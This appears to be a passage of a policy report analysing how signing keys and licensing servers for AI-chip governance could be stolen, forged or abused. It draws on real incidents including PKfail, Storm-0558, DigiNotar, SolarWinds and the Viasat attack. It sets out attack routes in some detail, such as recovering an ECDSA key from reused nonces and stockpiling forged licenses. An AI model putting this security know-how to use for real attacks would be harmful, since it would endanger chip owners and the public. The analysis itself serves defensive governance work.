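The MSI leak also affected other companies' products. The leaked files included a key for unlocking certain Intel functions, and researchers found the same key in use on products from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. The year before, another leak had exposed Boot Guard keys belonging to Lenovo and its manufacturing partner LCFC. Binarly (2023) later found that devices from Supermicro and Intel relied on one of those keys. Customers of these companies had no way of knowing that they depended on a secret that a different company had failed to keep.

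Intel told BleepingComputer that system manufacturers generate their own Boot Guard keys and that the leaked ones were not Intel's signing keys. Binarly thought Intel might be generating keys for some manufacturers, because different manufacturers shared the same keys. Either account is possible, since the manufacturers could also have copied a key from a common supplier. Binarly also found a private key for the Intel Integrated Sensor Hub, a small component with its own firmware. Intel sometimes lets manufacturers sign that firmware, but this key appeared to be the one for Intel's own version. If so, it is a rare public example of a leaked key that a major chip maker used for its own firmware.

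In the most recent case, Clevo, which builds laptops for other brands, distributed the Boot Guard private keys inside its own firmware updates, so anyone who downloaded an update had them. Binarly learned of this in 2025, and its *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) reports that the package contained both keys in the chain and that some of the affected devices had received updates only a few months earlier.

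### PKfail: test keys in finished products

Secure Boot is another startup check on PCs, which decides whether the computer may load an operating system. Its top-level key is called the platform key, and anyone who holds the private half can change the lists of software that the computer will accept.

American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to many PC makers, included a sample platform key with its product. The key was labeled as untrusted, and each manufacturer was supposed to replace it with its own, but several major manufacturers never did, according to SecurityWeek. In 2022, the private half of one test key appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, apparently by accident. This made it a master key for products from companies that had never been breached themselves.

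Binarly's *PKFail* (2024) announced the problem in July. Candid.Technology reported 22 different untrusted keys and almost 900 devices, with affected firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024. Other early reports gave 513 models. By September the count had reached 972, of which about 490 used the key from GitHub. TechSpot reported that the test keys had also been found in voting machines, medical devices and cash machines.

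Binarly also let the public upload firmware for checking. *PKfail* (2024), a conference talk, reports 10,095 uploaded images, of which 791 (7.8 percent) contained an untrusted key. (The slides give 8.5 percent, which is the ratio of images with an untrusted key to images without one.) People with doubts about their computers were more likely to upload firmware, so the sample was not random. But Binarly's own collection of tens of thousands of images gave a similar result, a little over 10 percent.

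The German magazine *c't* had already found the test key in mini PCs from two Chinese companies, according to heise online's *UEFI Secure Boot*. The mistake was easy to recognize because the key's label identified it as a test key, but it took twelve years for anyone to measure how common the problem was.

Unlike the Boot Guard fingerprint, a platform key is stored in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the repair of software flaws, told owners to install updated firmware or replace the key with a tool from Microsoft and its partners. This fixes a computer completely if its maker still publishes updates and somebody installs them, but neither is certain for a cash machine or an old medical device.

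A test key left in place would do more harm in Petrie's off-switch design, because it would be built into the chip's wiring, where nobody could replace it. Engineers would need a private key to test early versions, and if the matching public key stayed in the final design, every chip would accept licenses from anyone who had kept the private key. Petrie's audit of the final design should catch this. PKfail is a reason to take that audit seriously, because dozens of manufacturers missed an error they could have spotted by reading the key's label.

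### The PlayStation 3 key, 2010

Sony's PlayStation 3 console ran only software with a valid Sony signature. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed at a hacker conference in Germany that a mistake in those signatures let outsiders calculate the private key without stealing it. Four days later, George Hotz, known for unlocking iPhones, published the console's root key, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Anyone could then use the key to sign a program that the console would accept as Sony's.

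Sony used ECDSA signatures, each of which combines the private key, a digest of the message and a secret random number that the signer must choose afresh every time (Trail of Bits, *ECDSA*, 2020). Sony's software had used the same secret number in several signatures, as Grieu (2011) noted in a discussion among cryptographers.

A simplified formula shows why this is fatal. Suppose a signature is

signature = random number + (private key × digest)

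and a company signs two messages, with digests of 3 and 5, using the same random number. The signatures are 31 and 45. The digests differ by 2 and the signatures by 14, so the private key must be 7, and the random number must be 10. If the company had chosen a new random number for the second message, an outsider would have two equations with three unknowns and no way to solve them. ECDSA uses a more complicated formula and much larger numbers, but the reasoning is the same.

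Storing the key more securely would not have helped Sony, because the key could be calculated from signatures that Sony had distributed to the public. A hardware security module with the same flaw would not have helped either. ImperialViolet (2013), a cryptographer's blog, recommends calculating the secret number from the private key and the message together, so that it differs for every message without depending on a random number generator. Ed25519, a newer type of signature, always works this way.

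The same post also warns that if each signature leaks even a few bits of its secret number, enough signatures will reveal the key. A game company signs relatively few programs, but at the rates in Petrie's 2025 estimate, the owner of one licensed chip would collect 730,000 signatures a year. If the regulator used ECDSA, a very slight fault in its random numbers might be enough to expose the key.

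### Factoring, and keys that must last for years

An attacker can also try to compute a private key from the public key alone. For RSA, this means factoring a very large number. Researchers measure progress with published challenge numbers, and from 2020 until September 2026 the largest one factored was 829 bits long.

On September 3, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used AI agents to help factor an 862-bit challenge number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that he had used the company's model Claude and otherwise idle graphics processors. The advance was in engineering, because the agents made an established mathematical method, the number field sieve, run well on graphics processors.

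Cook estimated in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit secret key. Manufacturers no longer choose RSA keys this short, but some older devices have 1,024-bit keys. By the usual formula for the sieve's running time, a 1,024-bit number is only about 30 times harder to factor than the 896-bit number, and Weis thought many organizations with large fleets of graphics processors could now factor one. Most systems today use 2,048-bit keys. By the same formula, a number of that length is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number, which agrees with the estimate on the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

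Later results have made the shorter keys look weaker. A September attack greatly reduced the computing needed to forge signatures in "textbook" RSA, the bare arithmetic without the formatting that signing standards add. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) described the attack as within reach of governments but not yet very practical. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a more efficient way to factor 1,024-bit keys and another to forge signatures made with them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure.

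A website operator worried about these results can switch to a longer key in an afternoon, but a chipmaker that builds a public key into a chip's fuses or wiring has to choose a length that will stay secure for as long as anyone might want to run the chip. NIST intends to deprecate 2,048-bit RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, so a chip sold in 2028 with such a key would be relying on a disallowed key length if it ran for more than seven years. Much of the concern behind those dates is about quantum computers, which could in theory factor keys of this length but have so far factored numbers only up to 21.

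A chip designer could use one of the newer signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers, but these have been tested for less time. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a paper about theoretical attacks on post-quantum algorithms. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that AI companies still support the move to post-quantum methods. The designer could reduce the risk by wiring in two public keys of different types and requiring a valid signature for each, so that a mathematical advance against one would not be enough. This would take more circuitry, and the regulator would have another private key to protect.

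An attacker who computes a private key can use it just like a stolen one, and its owner is even less likely to notice. The attacker needs only the public key, which is in every chip, so there is no break-in to a building or network to detect.

### The cases closest to an AI chip's firmware key

| Key | Where the device keeps its public half | Can the owner make devices reject it? | Nearest counterpart in chip licensing |
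|---|---|---|---|
| Realtek, JMicron and Nvidia certificates | In a certificate attached to the program | Partly, and older Windows versions may ignore the revocation | Driver software on the computer that hosts the chip |
| Boot Guard keys | As a fingerprint in fuses | No, if both keys in the chain leak | The root key for a chip's firmware, or a license key in the wiring |
| AMI test key | In rewritable memory | Yes, one machine at a time | The regulator's public key inside updatable firmware |
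| PlayStation 3 root key | In the console | Not if the console's owner refuses updates | The firmware-signing key on a smuggled chip |

Thefts of ordinary code-signing certificates are the weakest guide to the risk facing AI chip keys. Stuxnet's creators could choose among many publishers' certificates, whereas someone who wants to forge firmware for an Nvidia chip needs Nvidia's key. A chip maker also has far more reason to guard that key than Realtek had to guard a certificate for its drivers. Stuxnet does show that a capable group will steal signing keys from hardware companies, more than once, when it needs them for an important operation. A key that controlled the world's AI chips would be more valuable than either of the two stolen for Stuxnet.

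Boot Guard is the best technical match. Its keys control firmware, the hardware holds a permanent fingerprint of them, and a leak can't be fixed on machines already sold. But the companies that lost these keys were computer makers, and Clevo's carelessness is weak evidence of how Nvidia protects its most important secrets. The sensor hub key is the only case here that seems to involve a major chip maker's own firmware, and it covered a minor component. ServeTheHome's *Intel Boot Guard OEM private key allegedly leaked* warned that a leak at a company the size of Intel, AMD or Nvidia could have an enormous effect on everyone downstream.

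The PlayStation case is the closest match to AI chips in terms of the owner's motive. The owner of an MSI computer doesn't want forged firmware and will help keep it out, but many PlayStation owners wanted to run software that Sony had not approved. They also had the console at home, with unlimited time to work on it. Someone with a warehouse of smuggled AI chips would have the same motive, access and time, and could afford to hire experts.

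Nvidia might recover from the theft of a firmware-signing key better than MSI could, since the H100 supports key revocation. But a smuggler could stay on the old firmware and keep using the stolen key.

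## Attacks on servers that sign: Microsoft in 2023 and DigiNotar in 2011

A company that signs firmware may use its key only a few times a month. A licensing server with a live connection would answer signing requests from other computers all day, possibly thousands of times a second. The most similar existing systems sign login tokens for cloud services and certificates for websites, and intruders have successfully attacked both.

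### What a login token does

When Alice signs in to her cloud mailbox, an identity server checks her password and gives her browser a token, which is a short signed statement that she is Alice and may open her mail until 3 p.m. The browser sends the token to the mail server with each request. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox without seeing her password. An AI chip's license works much the same way, except that it specifies a chip and an amount of use.

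The mail server also has to check that the right key made the signature. Microsoft runs two identity systems, an older one for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and a newer one, now called Entra ID, for companies and governments. Each has its own signing keys, and a token signed with a consumer key should never open a government mailbox.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to get into many Exchange Online mailboxes. It signed the tokens with a Microsoft consumer signing key from 2016 that it had obtained. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily and supplied much of the Board's information.

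Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group was based in China. Google found a link between at least one entity tied to the group and the attackers who broke into Google in 2009, and the Board also mentions a link to the 2011 theft of RSA's SecurID seeds. If these links are right, some of the same people have targeted the secrets behind login systems for well over a decade.

### Why a 2016 key still worked in 2023

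Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It told the Board that strengthening the consumer key systems had caused unforeseen difficulties and delayed its retirement.

Microsoft's enterprise identity system rotated its keys automatically, but staff rotated the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, a major cloud outage linked to this manual process led Microsoft to stop rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic system to alert the responsible teams to the age of active keys. In 2023, its mail servers still trusted a seven-year-old key.

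Microsoft stopped key rotation because of an outage, and the planned automatic replacement was still not in place when the attack began. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the decision to stop rotation a troubling example of the company giving security too low a priority. It did not report that anyone at Microsoft had admitted to fearing another outage.

Automation can go wrong too. On March 15, 2021, Teams, Exchange and other Microsoft services failed for at least two hours (Mackie, 2021, *What Happened with This Week's Azure AD Outage*). According to Microsoft's early explanation, quoted by The Stack, an automated system routinely removed signing keys that were no longer in use. Staff had marked one key to be kept longer, but a bug made the system ignore the mark and remove the key. The Board did not name the outage that ended manual rotation, and this may have been a different one.

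A regulator would face the same temptation to leave an old key in place. Suppose it replaces its license-signing key, but 2 percent of a million chips have missed the update containing the new public key. Those 20,000 chips will stop when their current licenses run out, though most of their owners will have done nothing wrong. The regulator could prevent this by using the old key for a few more months, but a thief with a copy could also keep using it during that time.

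### Why a consumer key opened government mail

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes the other half of the problem, a programming error. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both identity systems in one place to help developers whose applications served both kinds of customer. Its documentation explained which keys to accept for which accounts. But the software library it gave developers checked only that a signature was valid, and left them to check that the key was the right kind.

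Microsoft's mail system started using the combined list in 2022. Its developers assumed that the library did both checks and didn't add the missing one. From then on, the server would open a company's mailbox for a token signed with a consumer key.

The stolen key may therefore have become much more powerful while the group held it. Microsoft suspects that the group took the key in 2021, when it should have opened only consumer mailboxes. After the mistaken change in 2022, it could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, the company's cloud mail service.

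The key could also have given the group access to other applications that relied on Microsoft's identity systems. Microsoft was confident that the group had used it only for mail, and thought the group had limited its targets to avoid detection. The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of what the key could do.

### How the State Department noticed

The group is first known to have accessed mailboxes on May 15, 2023. Earlier access cannot be ruled out because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion. The State Department detected it because the department paid for a premium license that included a log of every access to its mailboxes.

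The department's security staff had used this log to learn which applications normally read its mail, and had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag departures from that pattern. They noticed something odd on June 15, and the rule raised several alerts on Friday, June 16. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) recommends the same kind of monitoring to other organizations.

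Microsoft took ten more days to understand what was happening. The forged tokens looked genuine, so the company first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. On June 26, Microsoft realized that its own identity system had never issued the tokens.

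Few if any of the other victims had the premium log, and Microsoft could not supply past entries to customers who hadn't been paying for it. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the intrusion on June 23. It first said the group had taken data on June 21, but later found that the group's access went back to at least June 6.

Microsoft eventually counted 22 affected organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its targets there included people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing that month.

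### Blocking the key

Microsoft made its servers reject tokens signed with the 2016 key, then cleared stored approvals based on those tokens. Without the second step, some systems might have kept allowing access they had already granted. (A licensed chip has a similar problem, since it keeps running on the allowance it has already accepted.) By July 3, Microsoft had also corrected the mail system's check and replaced its other signing keys for consumer and enterprise accounts.

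The Cyber Safety Review Board says that Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24 and that the forged tokens were discovered on June 26, but does not explain the order. Whichever date is right, the block worked, and the group almost immediately began sending phishing emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

The group also kept trying to use the key after Microsoft's own servers had stopped signing with it. This helped the investigators, because every new signature had to come from the thieves. If a thief copied a license-signing key that the regulator was still using, the forged licenses would be mixed in with genuine ones until the regulator changed keys.

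### The missing explanation

Nobody outside the group is known to have found out how or when it got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned teams to test each one. They included an insider who stole the key when it was created and an adversary with a quantum computer.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation for how the attackers got the signing key. According to this account, a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump, to help engineers find the fault. The dump should have excluded the signing key, but a software error left it in. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated signing environment to the ordinary corporate network, where the attackers found it using an engineer's stolen account.

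Microsoft corrected this account on March 12, 2024. It had not found a crash dump containing the key, and the software error had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, rather than whether it could contain the key. The company still thought that operational mistakes had let the key leave that environment and that the group had reached the key through the engineer's account, but it had no logs showing the theft.

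The Board criticized the delay. Microsoft had recognized the error soon after publishing the post and told the Board about it in November 2023, but considered it "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found and closed the hole would misjudge their own risk.

Some evidence links the stolen account to the theft of the key. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had broken into the engineer's computer before the purchase. Between April and August 2021, the group used the account to look through documents about Microsoft's identity systems. This is the only other time Microsoft knows the group was in its network. That makes a connection plausible, but the Board found no direct evidence of one and couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys.

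A regulator in this position could replace its license-signing key in a day or two, if its chips could accept a new one. But it would not know whether the thief could steal the replacement the same way.

### What Microsoft has changed since

In its response to the Board, Microsoft (2024) made commitments including hardware storage for signing keys, fast automatic rotation, and separate keys for smaller groups of users. TechTarget reported that Microsoft announced that September that both identity systems now generated, stored and automatically rotated their token-signing keys in its managed hardware security modules. The change covered its public and US government clouds.

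Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) added that the company had moved the consumer signing service onto confidential virtual machines, which encrypt a program's memory while it runs so that somebody who controls the underlying computer can't simply read it. This would make it harder to steal a key or other secrets from a signing program's memory, roughly the kind of theft Microsoft had suspected in 2023. By November 2025, Microsoft had also moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign for Entra ID.

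Microsoft has also improved how its applications check tokens. It wants them all to use one standard library, so that developers can't leave out a check as the mail team did. The library covered 73 percent of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024, 90 percent in April 2025 and more than 94 percent by November 2025. The remainder still matters, because the 2023 attack needed only one faulty application.

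The company's latest figures are less specific about signing keys. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three objectives of its security program had reached their target and twelve had made significant progress, but the report's overview does not identify them. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) sets a goal of moving critical products to quantum-resistant methods by 2029, which will mean replacing many keys again.

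All these figures come from Microsoft. They describe real progress on the weaknesses the Board identified, but the company made most of it only after the theft. A government agency running a licensing server would probably have less money and fewer specialists than Microsoft had in 2021.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. Browsers worldwide trusted its certificates, and the Dutch government used them for official services. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, in a physically secure room, on a part of the network with no direct internet connection. An intruder was still able to use those keys, as described in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security company that investigated the break-in.

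The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, 2011, and worked inward through other machines, reaching the certificate servers on July 1. On July 10, the intruder issued the first fraudulent certificate. Investigators identified 531 and warned that their list was incomplete.

An intruder who controlled a certificate server could get signatures from the module only while the matching private key was active, and activating a key took a smartcard. But the servers' logs showed that some of them had been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, which also required an active key. Somebody had apparently left the keys active so that this could continue. The intruder could then send requests to the module and receive valid signatures without having a copy of the key. The smartcard for one key, which signed certificates used in shop payments, had reportedly stayed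 in a vault throughout, and if so the intruder could not have used that key.

DigiNotar found some of the certificates on July 19, when staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates issued with the company's records. It revoked the ones it knew about and thought the matter was over. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which somebody soon used to impersonate Google to people in Iran and intercept their traffic. The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses that had encountered the certificate, 95 percent of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of people, since several users can share an address and one user can have several.

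An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack on August 28, 2011, by asking about a warning in Chrome. Google had given Chrome an extra check for certificates on Google's own sites. The certificate had a valid DigiNotar signature, but Chrome rejected it because DigiNotar was not an authority it accepted for those sites. Microsoft's mail server had no comparable check in 2023.

The certificate servers stored their logs on their own disks, where the intruder had altered them, so nobody could tell which certificates were genuine. On September 3 the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on September 20. The government couldn't drop the certificates at once. It revoked those for its own services on September 28, and its tax administration kept using some of them beyond November because it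 considered the remaining risk minimal.

### ASUS and SolarWinds

Attackers can also get a company to sign malware as part of its normal work. In 2018, somebody put altered copies of ASUS's update program, with valid ASUS signatures, on the company's own download servers. The security company Kaspersky revealed this in March 2019. It found that about 57,000 of its customers had installed an altered copy and estimated that the total might be a million. The malware targeted only about 600 machines, which it identified by the addresses of their network hardware.

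The attack on ASUS may belong with the stolen code-signing certificates, because the attackers could have copied the company's keys. But Kaspersky's researchers found that every altered copy was based on the same ASUS program from 2015, which they thought suggested that the attackers could reach the system that signed programs but not the one that built new versions.

The SolarWinds case is clearer. SolarWinds makes Orion, which companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence broke into the computer that turned Orion's source code into a finished program. Their malware waited for each build to begin, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterward. SolarWinds then signed the result, as it did every release, and distributed it between March and June 2020.

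Up to 18,000 customers received the malicious update. The hackers broke further into the networks of only a small fraction, which the White House put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation that December, after the hackers broke into its own network. In some networks, the hackers also stole the keys that sign login tokens and used them to forge tokens.

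Better protection for SolarWinds' signing key would not have prevented the attack, because the company's staff intended to sign the update and did not know its contents had changed.

### Three ways a licensing server could fail

These cases involve three distinct failures, and a hardware security module prevents only one of them.

| Failure | Past example | Equivalent in chip licensing | Does a hardware security module prevent it? |
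|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker copies the key | Microsoft's 2016 key | A thief signs licenses on a private computer | Yes, if the key has never been outside the module |
| An attacker misuses the signing service | DigiNotar, SolarWinds and probably ASUS | An intruder gets the regulator's own system to sign licenses for smuggled chips | No |
| The checker accepts a key it should refuse | Microsoft's mail system | A chip accepts a license signed with a test key, or with a key meant for other chips | No |

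A thief who copies a license-signing key can forge licenses without further contact with the regulator. Removing the thief from the regulator's network doesn't stop the forgery, and the forged licenses don't appear in the regulator's records. A hardware security module is a good defense against copying as long as it generates the key internally and any backup copies stay in similar modules.

A signing module can check whether a request comes from an authorized computer, but not whether the computer's owner still controls it. An intruder on the licensing server could send the module the device IDs of smuggled chips and get back genuine licenses. Under Petrie's firmware design, a year of weekly licenses for 10,000 chips would take 520,000 signatures, which one of the fastest modules could make in 26 seconds. The intruder could keep those licenses even after the regulator found the break-in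 and cut off access. The nonces in Petrie's off-switch design would make it harder to stockpile licenses this way.

Taking the key off the network would keep out an intruder like the one at DigiNotar, but it would not necessarily stop an attack like the one on SolarWinds. Suppose the regulator's staff carry a list of approved chips to an isolated computer once a month and sign a license for each. If an attacker had already added 10,000 IDs, which would be 1% of a list of a million, the staff could follow every rule and still sign 10,000 valid licenses for the attacker.

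DigiNotar's routine test detected fraudulent certificates as soon as staff repaired it, nine days after the first one was issued. A regulator might detect fraudulent licenses in a similar way, by checking the record of signed licenses against a separate list of approved chips. Any license without a matching chip on the list would stand out, unless the intruder had changed both records.

A chip can accept the wrong key because of a fault in its hardware or firmware, even if the regulator has guarded its most important key perfectly. A chip maker might use one key to sign licenses for data-center chips and another, less carefully protected, to sign trial licenses for test machines. If the firmware contains both public keys and checks only that a license's signature matches one of them, anybody who steals the trial signing key can license data-center chips. Microsoft's developers made this kind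 of mistake with a system that their own company had designed and documented.

Microsoft could fix its mail system within days because it ran the servers that checked signatures. A regulator would have to rely on the chips' owners to install a fix, and smugglers would refuse.

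## What an attacker could do with each key or server

An attacker who destroyed every copy of a regulator's license-signing key could shut down other people's AI chips, which would stop as their licenses ran out. Key escrow did not carry this danger, because destroying Clipper's escrow database would have ended police access but left every telephone working.

An attack on a licensing scheme can enable chips that the regulator has not approved, disable chips that it has approved, or do both.

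| Target | What the attacker gains | Who suffers | Would anyone notice? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow database (both agents' key parts and key numbers) | With the family key, the contents of every Clipper call the thief can record | Clipper users and the people they call | Probably not | New chips for everyone; old recordings stay readable |
| Family key | The serial numbers of the chips on a call, and help in building telephones that evade the escrow | Users, whose contacts become visible, and the police | Only if evasive telephones turned up | New chips and new decrypt processors |
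| License-signing key | Licenses for any chip that accepts the key | The public, if dangerous users get chips | Only through inspections or reports of used licenses | A firmware update, or nothing short of new chips if the public key is in the wiring |
| Firmware-signing key | Control of any chip on which the attacker can install firmware | Chip owners and the public | Quickly if chips stop, perhaps never if they run without permission or leak data | Revocation and an update, which smugglers will refuse |
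| Licensing server | Genuine licenses for smuggled chips, and the power to refuse other people's | The public and the refused customers | Refusals quickly, extra licenses only by comparing records | A rebuilt server; some licenses already issued may stay usable |
| Chip registry | A list of who has which chips and where, and influence over who gets licenses | Chip owners and the public | Deletions quickly, copying and false additions perhaps never | Backups, sales records and inspections |

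Enabling attacks are hard to notice because honest customers still get their licenses and have no reason to complain. If a disabling attack stops their chips, they will call the regulator within hours.

### Running chips without permission

A thief who copies the license-signing key can license chips from a private computer. Under Petrie's off-switch design, 10,000 chips with 1,000 security blocks each, licensed twice a day, would need about 230 signatures a second, which one ordinary server could produce.

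The chip's firmware could limit even this thief. In Petrie's design, the chip checks that the allowance in a license is reasonable, rejecting a negative number, for example. Without a maximum allowance, one forged license could last for the chip's whole life. If the chip also rejected any allowance longer than a week, forged licenses would use up its limited supply of fuses just as genuine ones do, and the chip would eventually stop working. Honest owners would face the same limit.

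Under the firmware design, a smuggler could instead use the firmware-signing key to remove the licensing check. Petrie notes that a chip maker's employee could do similar damage by hiding a backdoor in an official release, without stealing the key. Under the off-switch design, each security block treats everything outside itself as untrusted, so forged firmware cannot increase a block's allowance.

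An intruder on the licensing server has a less lasting advantage. After the regulator removes the intruder, the smuggled chips can run only until they use up their stockpiled licenses or, under the off-switch design, until their current allowance ends. The regulator can also delete false registry entries once an inspection exposes them.

### Stopping chips that run on licenses

Petrie's second security goal for the off-switch design is that attackers must not be able to use the security blocks to stop legitimate work. The design has no "off" command, and a valid license adds to a block's allowance, so a thief with the license-signing key can unlock chips but not stop them.

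In the firmware design, a thief who can forge licenses might be able to make a chip reject the regulator's genuine ones. The chip accepts a license only if its number is higher than the last one's, so a forged license with an enormous number and a tiny allowance would block the genuine licenses that follow. To get the chip to use the forgery, the thief would need access to the owner's computers or to the server that distributes licenses. Designers could prevent this attack by limiting how far the numbers may jump.

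Otherwise, an attacker who wants to stop the chips has to cut off their supply of genuine licenses or take control of their firmware.

In the off-switch design, an attacker would do the most lasting damage by destroying every copy of the license-signing key. No new key could replace it, so the chips would stop working permanently. For a million chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the loss would be $30 billion. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places. In the firmware design, the chip maker could send out a new public key, and no one's work would be interrupted if it did so before the current licenses expired.

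Blocking the channel between the chips and the regulator is easier, but the effect lasts only as long as the blockage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an owner can bring licenses to a disconnected chip on a physical drive. In the off-switch design, a courier would have to make a round trip, because the regulator needs the chip's nonces before it can sign a license. According to Petrie, each chip's nonces take up about 10 kilobytes, so those from 100,000 chips would total about a gigabyte and fit on a memory stick. The chips would need new licenses delivered before the old ones ran out and after every restart.

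An intruder who controls the licensing server could refuse one company's requests while approving everyone else's, and the refusals could pass for a clerical mistake or a change of policy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises a similar concern about designated chips that approve license requests, since sabotaging them could deny licenses to the party that depends on them. It suggests keeping authorized backups in highly secure locations.

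Malicious firmware could stop a chip in either design. In the off-switch design, it could make the on-chip controller discard licenses instead of passing them to the security blocks, so every allowance would run down to zero. An attacker with a stolen firmware-signing key could therefore shut these chips down, even though the key can't unlock them. The attacker would have to get the forged firmware onto each machine, but many owners would install it themselves if it appeared to be an update from the chip maker.

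### Chips that obey a shutdown order

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers more direct mechanisms that would let an authority restrict particular users' chips at its own discretion. These might help when a government lets some of its chips "go missing" and denies knowing where they are. But the paper warns that they would give governments much more power over individual users, which governments could abuse.

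If a chip accepts signed shutdown orders, anyone who steals the signing key can disable every chip the order reaches. Those would mostly be chips that law-abiding cloud companies keep online. A smuggler's chips would be in unknown places, shielded and disconnected from the internet, and Petrie chose expiring licenses because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to such chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, a million idle chips would cost $48 million a day in lost rent.

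The 2022 attack on Viasat, an American satellite internet company, shows how fast an attacker who controls a network's management system can disable the devices on it. On February 24, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders disabled modems on the company's KA-SAT network in Ukraine and across Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, they entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the system that managed the network, and used legitimate commands to overwrite data in the modems' memory. After a gradual decline, large numbers of modems dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

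Viasat published this account on March 30, 2022, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database from NATO's cyber defense center (CCDCOE). The company said there was no evidence that the attackers had used the normal process for updating modems. But its security chief, Mark Colaluca, later said at a conference that the attackers had reached a server that delivered software updates and had used it to spread the destructive program, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The later account is probably better, since it followed a longer investigation, but in both versions the modems accepted what their operator's own systems sent.

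Colaluca said 40,000 to 45,000 modems went offline and thousands never worked again. A factory reset could restore a modem, but Viasat found it quicker to replace many, and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements when it first described the attack. The attackers also flooded the network with requests, which kept people from reconnecting. The attack disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Viasat had not known that their operator depended on its service. A chip regulator might similarly know which company owned a data center but not which hospitals or factories relied on it.

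Whether a chip could recover from a false shutdown order depends on what the order does to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one proposal in which unlicensed chips slow to 1 percent of their normal performance. Their owners could resume work as soon as they got valid licenses. In another proposal, a security processor that detects physical tampering permanently disables the chip by blowing tiny fuses. An attacker who could trigger that response falsely would destroy the chip. The paper also mentions "region locking", which disables a chip that cannot prove its location. The servers that measure location would then be another target, because shutting them down could stop honest customers' chips.

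Nvidia opposes all such controls. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers, and cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The post lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that contain Nvidia processors. The argument is strong against chips that obey a shutdown order, as the Viasat attack shows, but weaker against expiring licenses, because a thief can't use the license-signing key to shut chips down. However, the post also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and that comparison fits any regulator, honest or dishonest, who has the power to refuse a license.

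The post is less accurate about Clipper. It claims that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software. The best-known flaw, which Blaze found, let users evade police access and did not expose them to attack.

### Reading and altering the registry

An attacker who only reads the chip registry learns where valuable equipment is and who uses it, but gains no licenses. This would help thieves choose a warehouse to rob, and help a foreign intelligence service judge a company's capacity to train AI models. Huizenga's amendment leaves the Commerce Department's record of exported chips optional. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with checking a treaty later. A complete record would also be more useful to a spy, and a leak could not be undone.

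An attacker who can alter the registry could add 10,000 smuggled chips under an approved company's name, and the regulator may then license them as a matter of routine. The attacker could also delete the records of 10,000 genuine chips, which may lead the regulator to refuse their owners' next requests. Deletions would probably be discovered quickly, because the owners would complain and could produce receipts. But an approved company might never see the false entries in its name unless the regulator regularly sent it a list of its registered chips to confirm.

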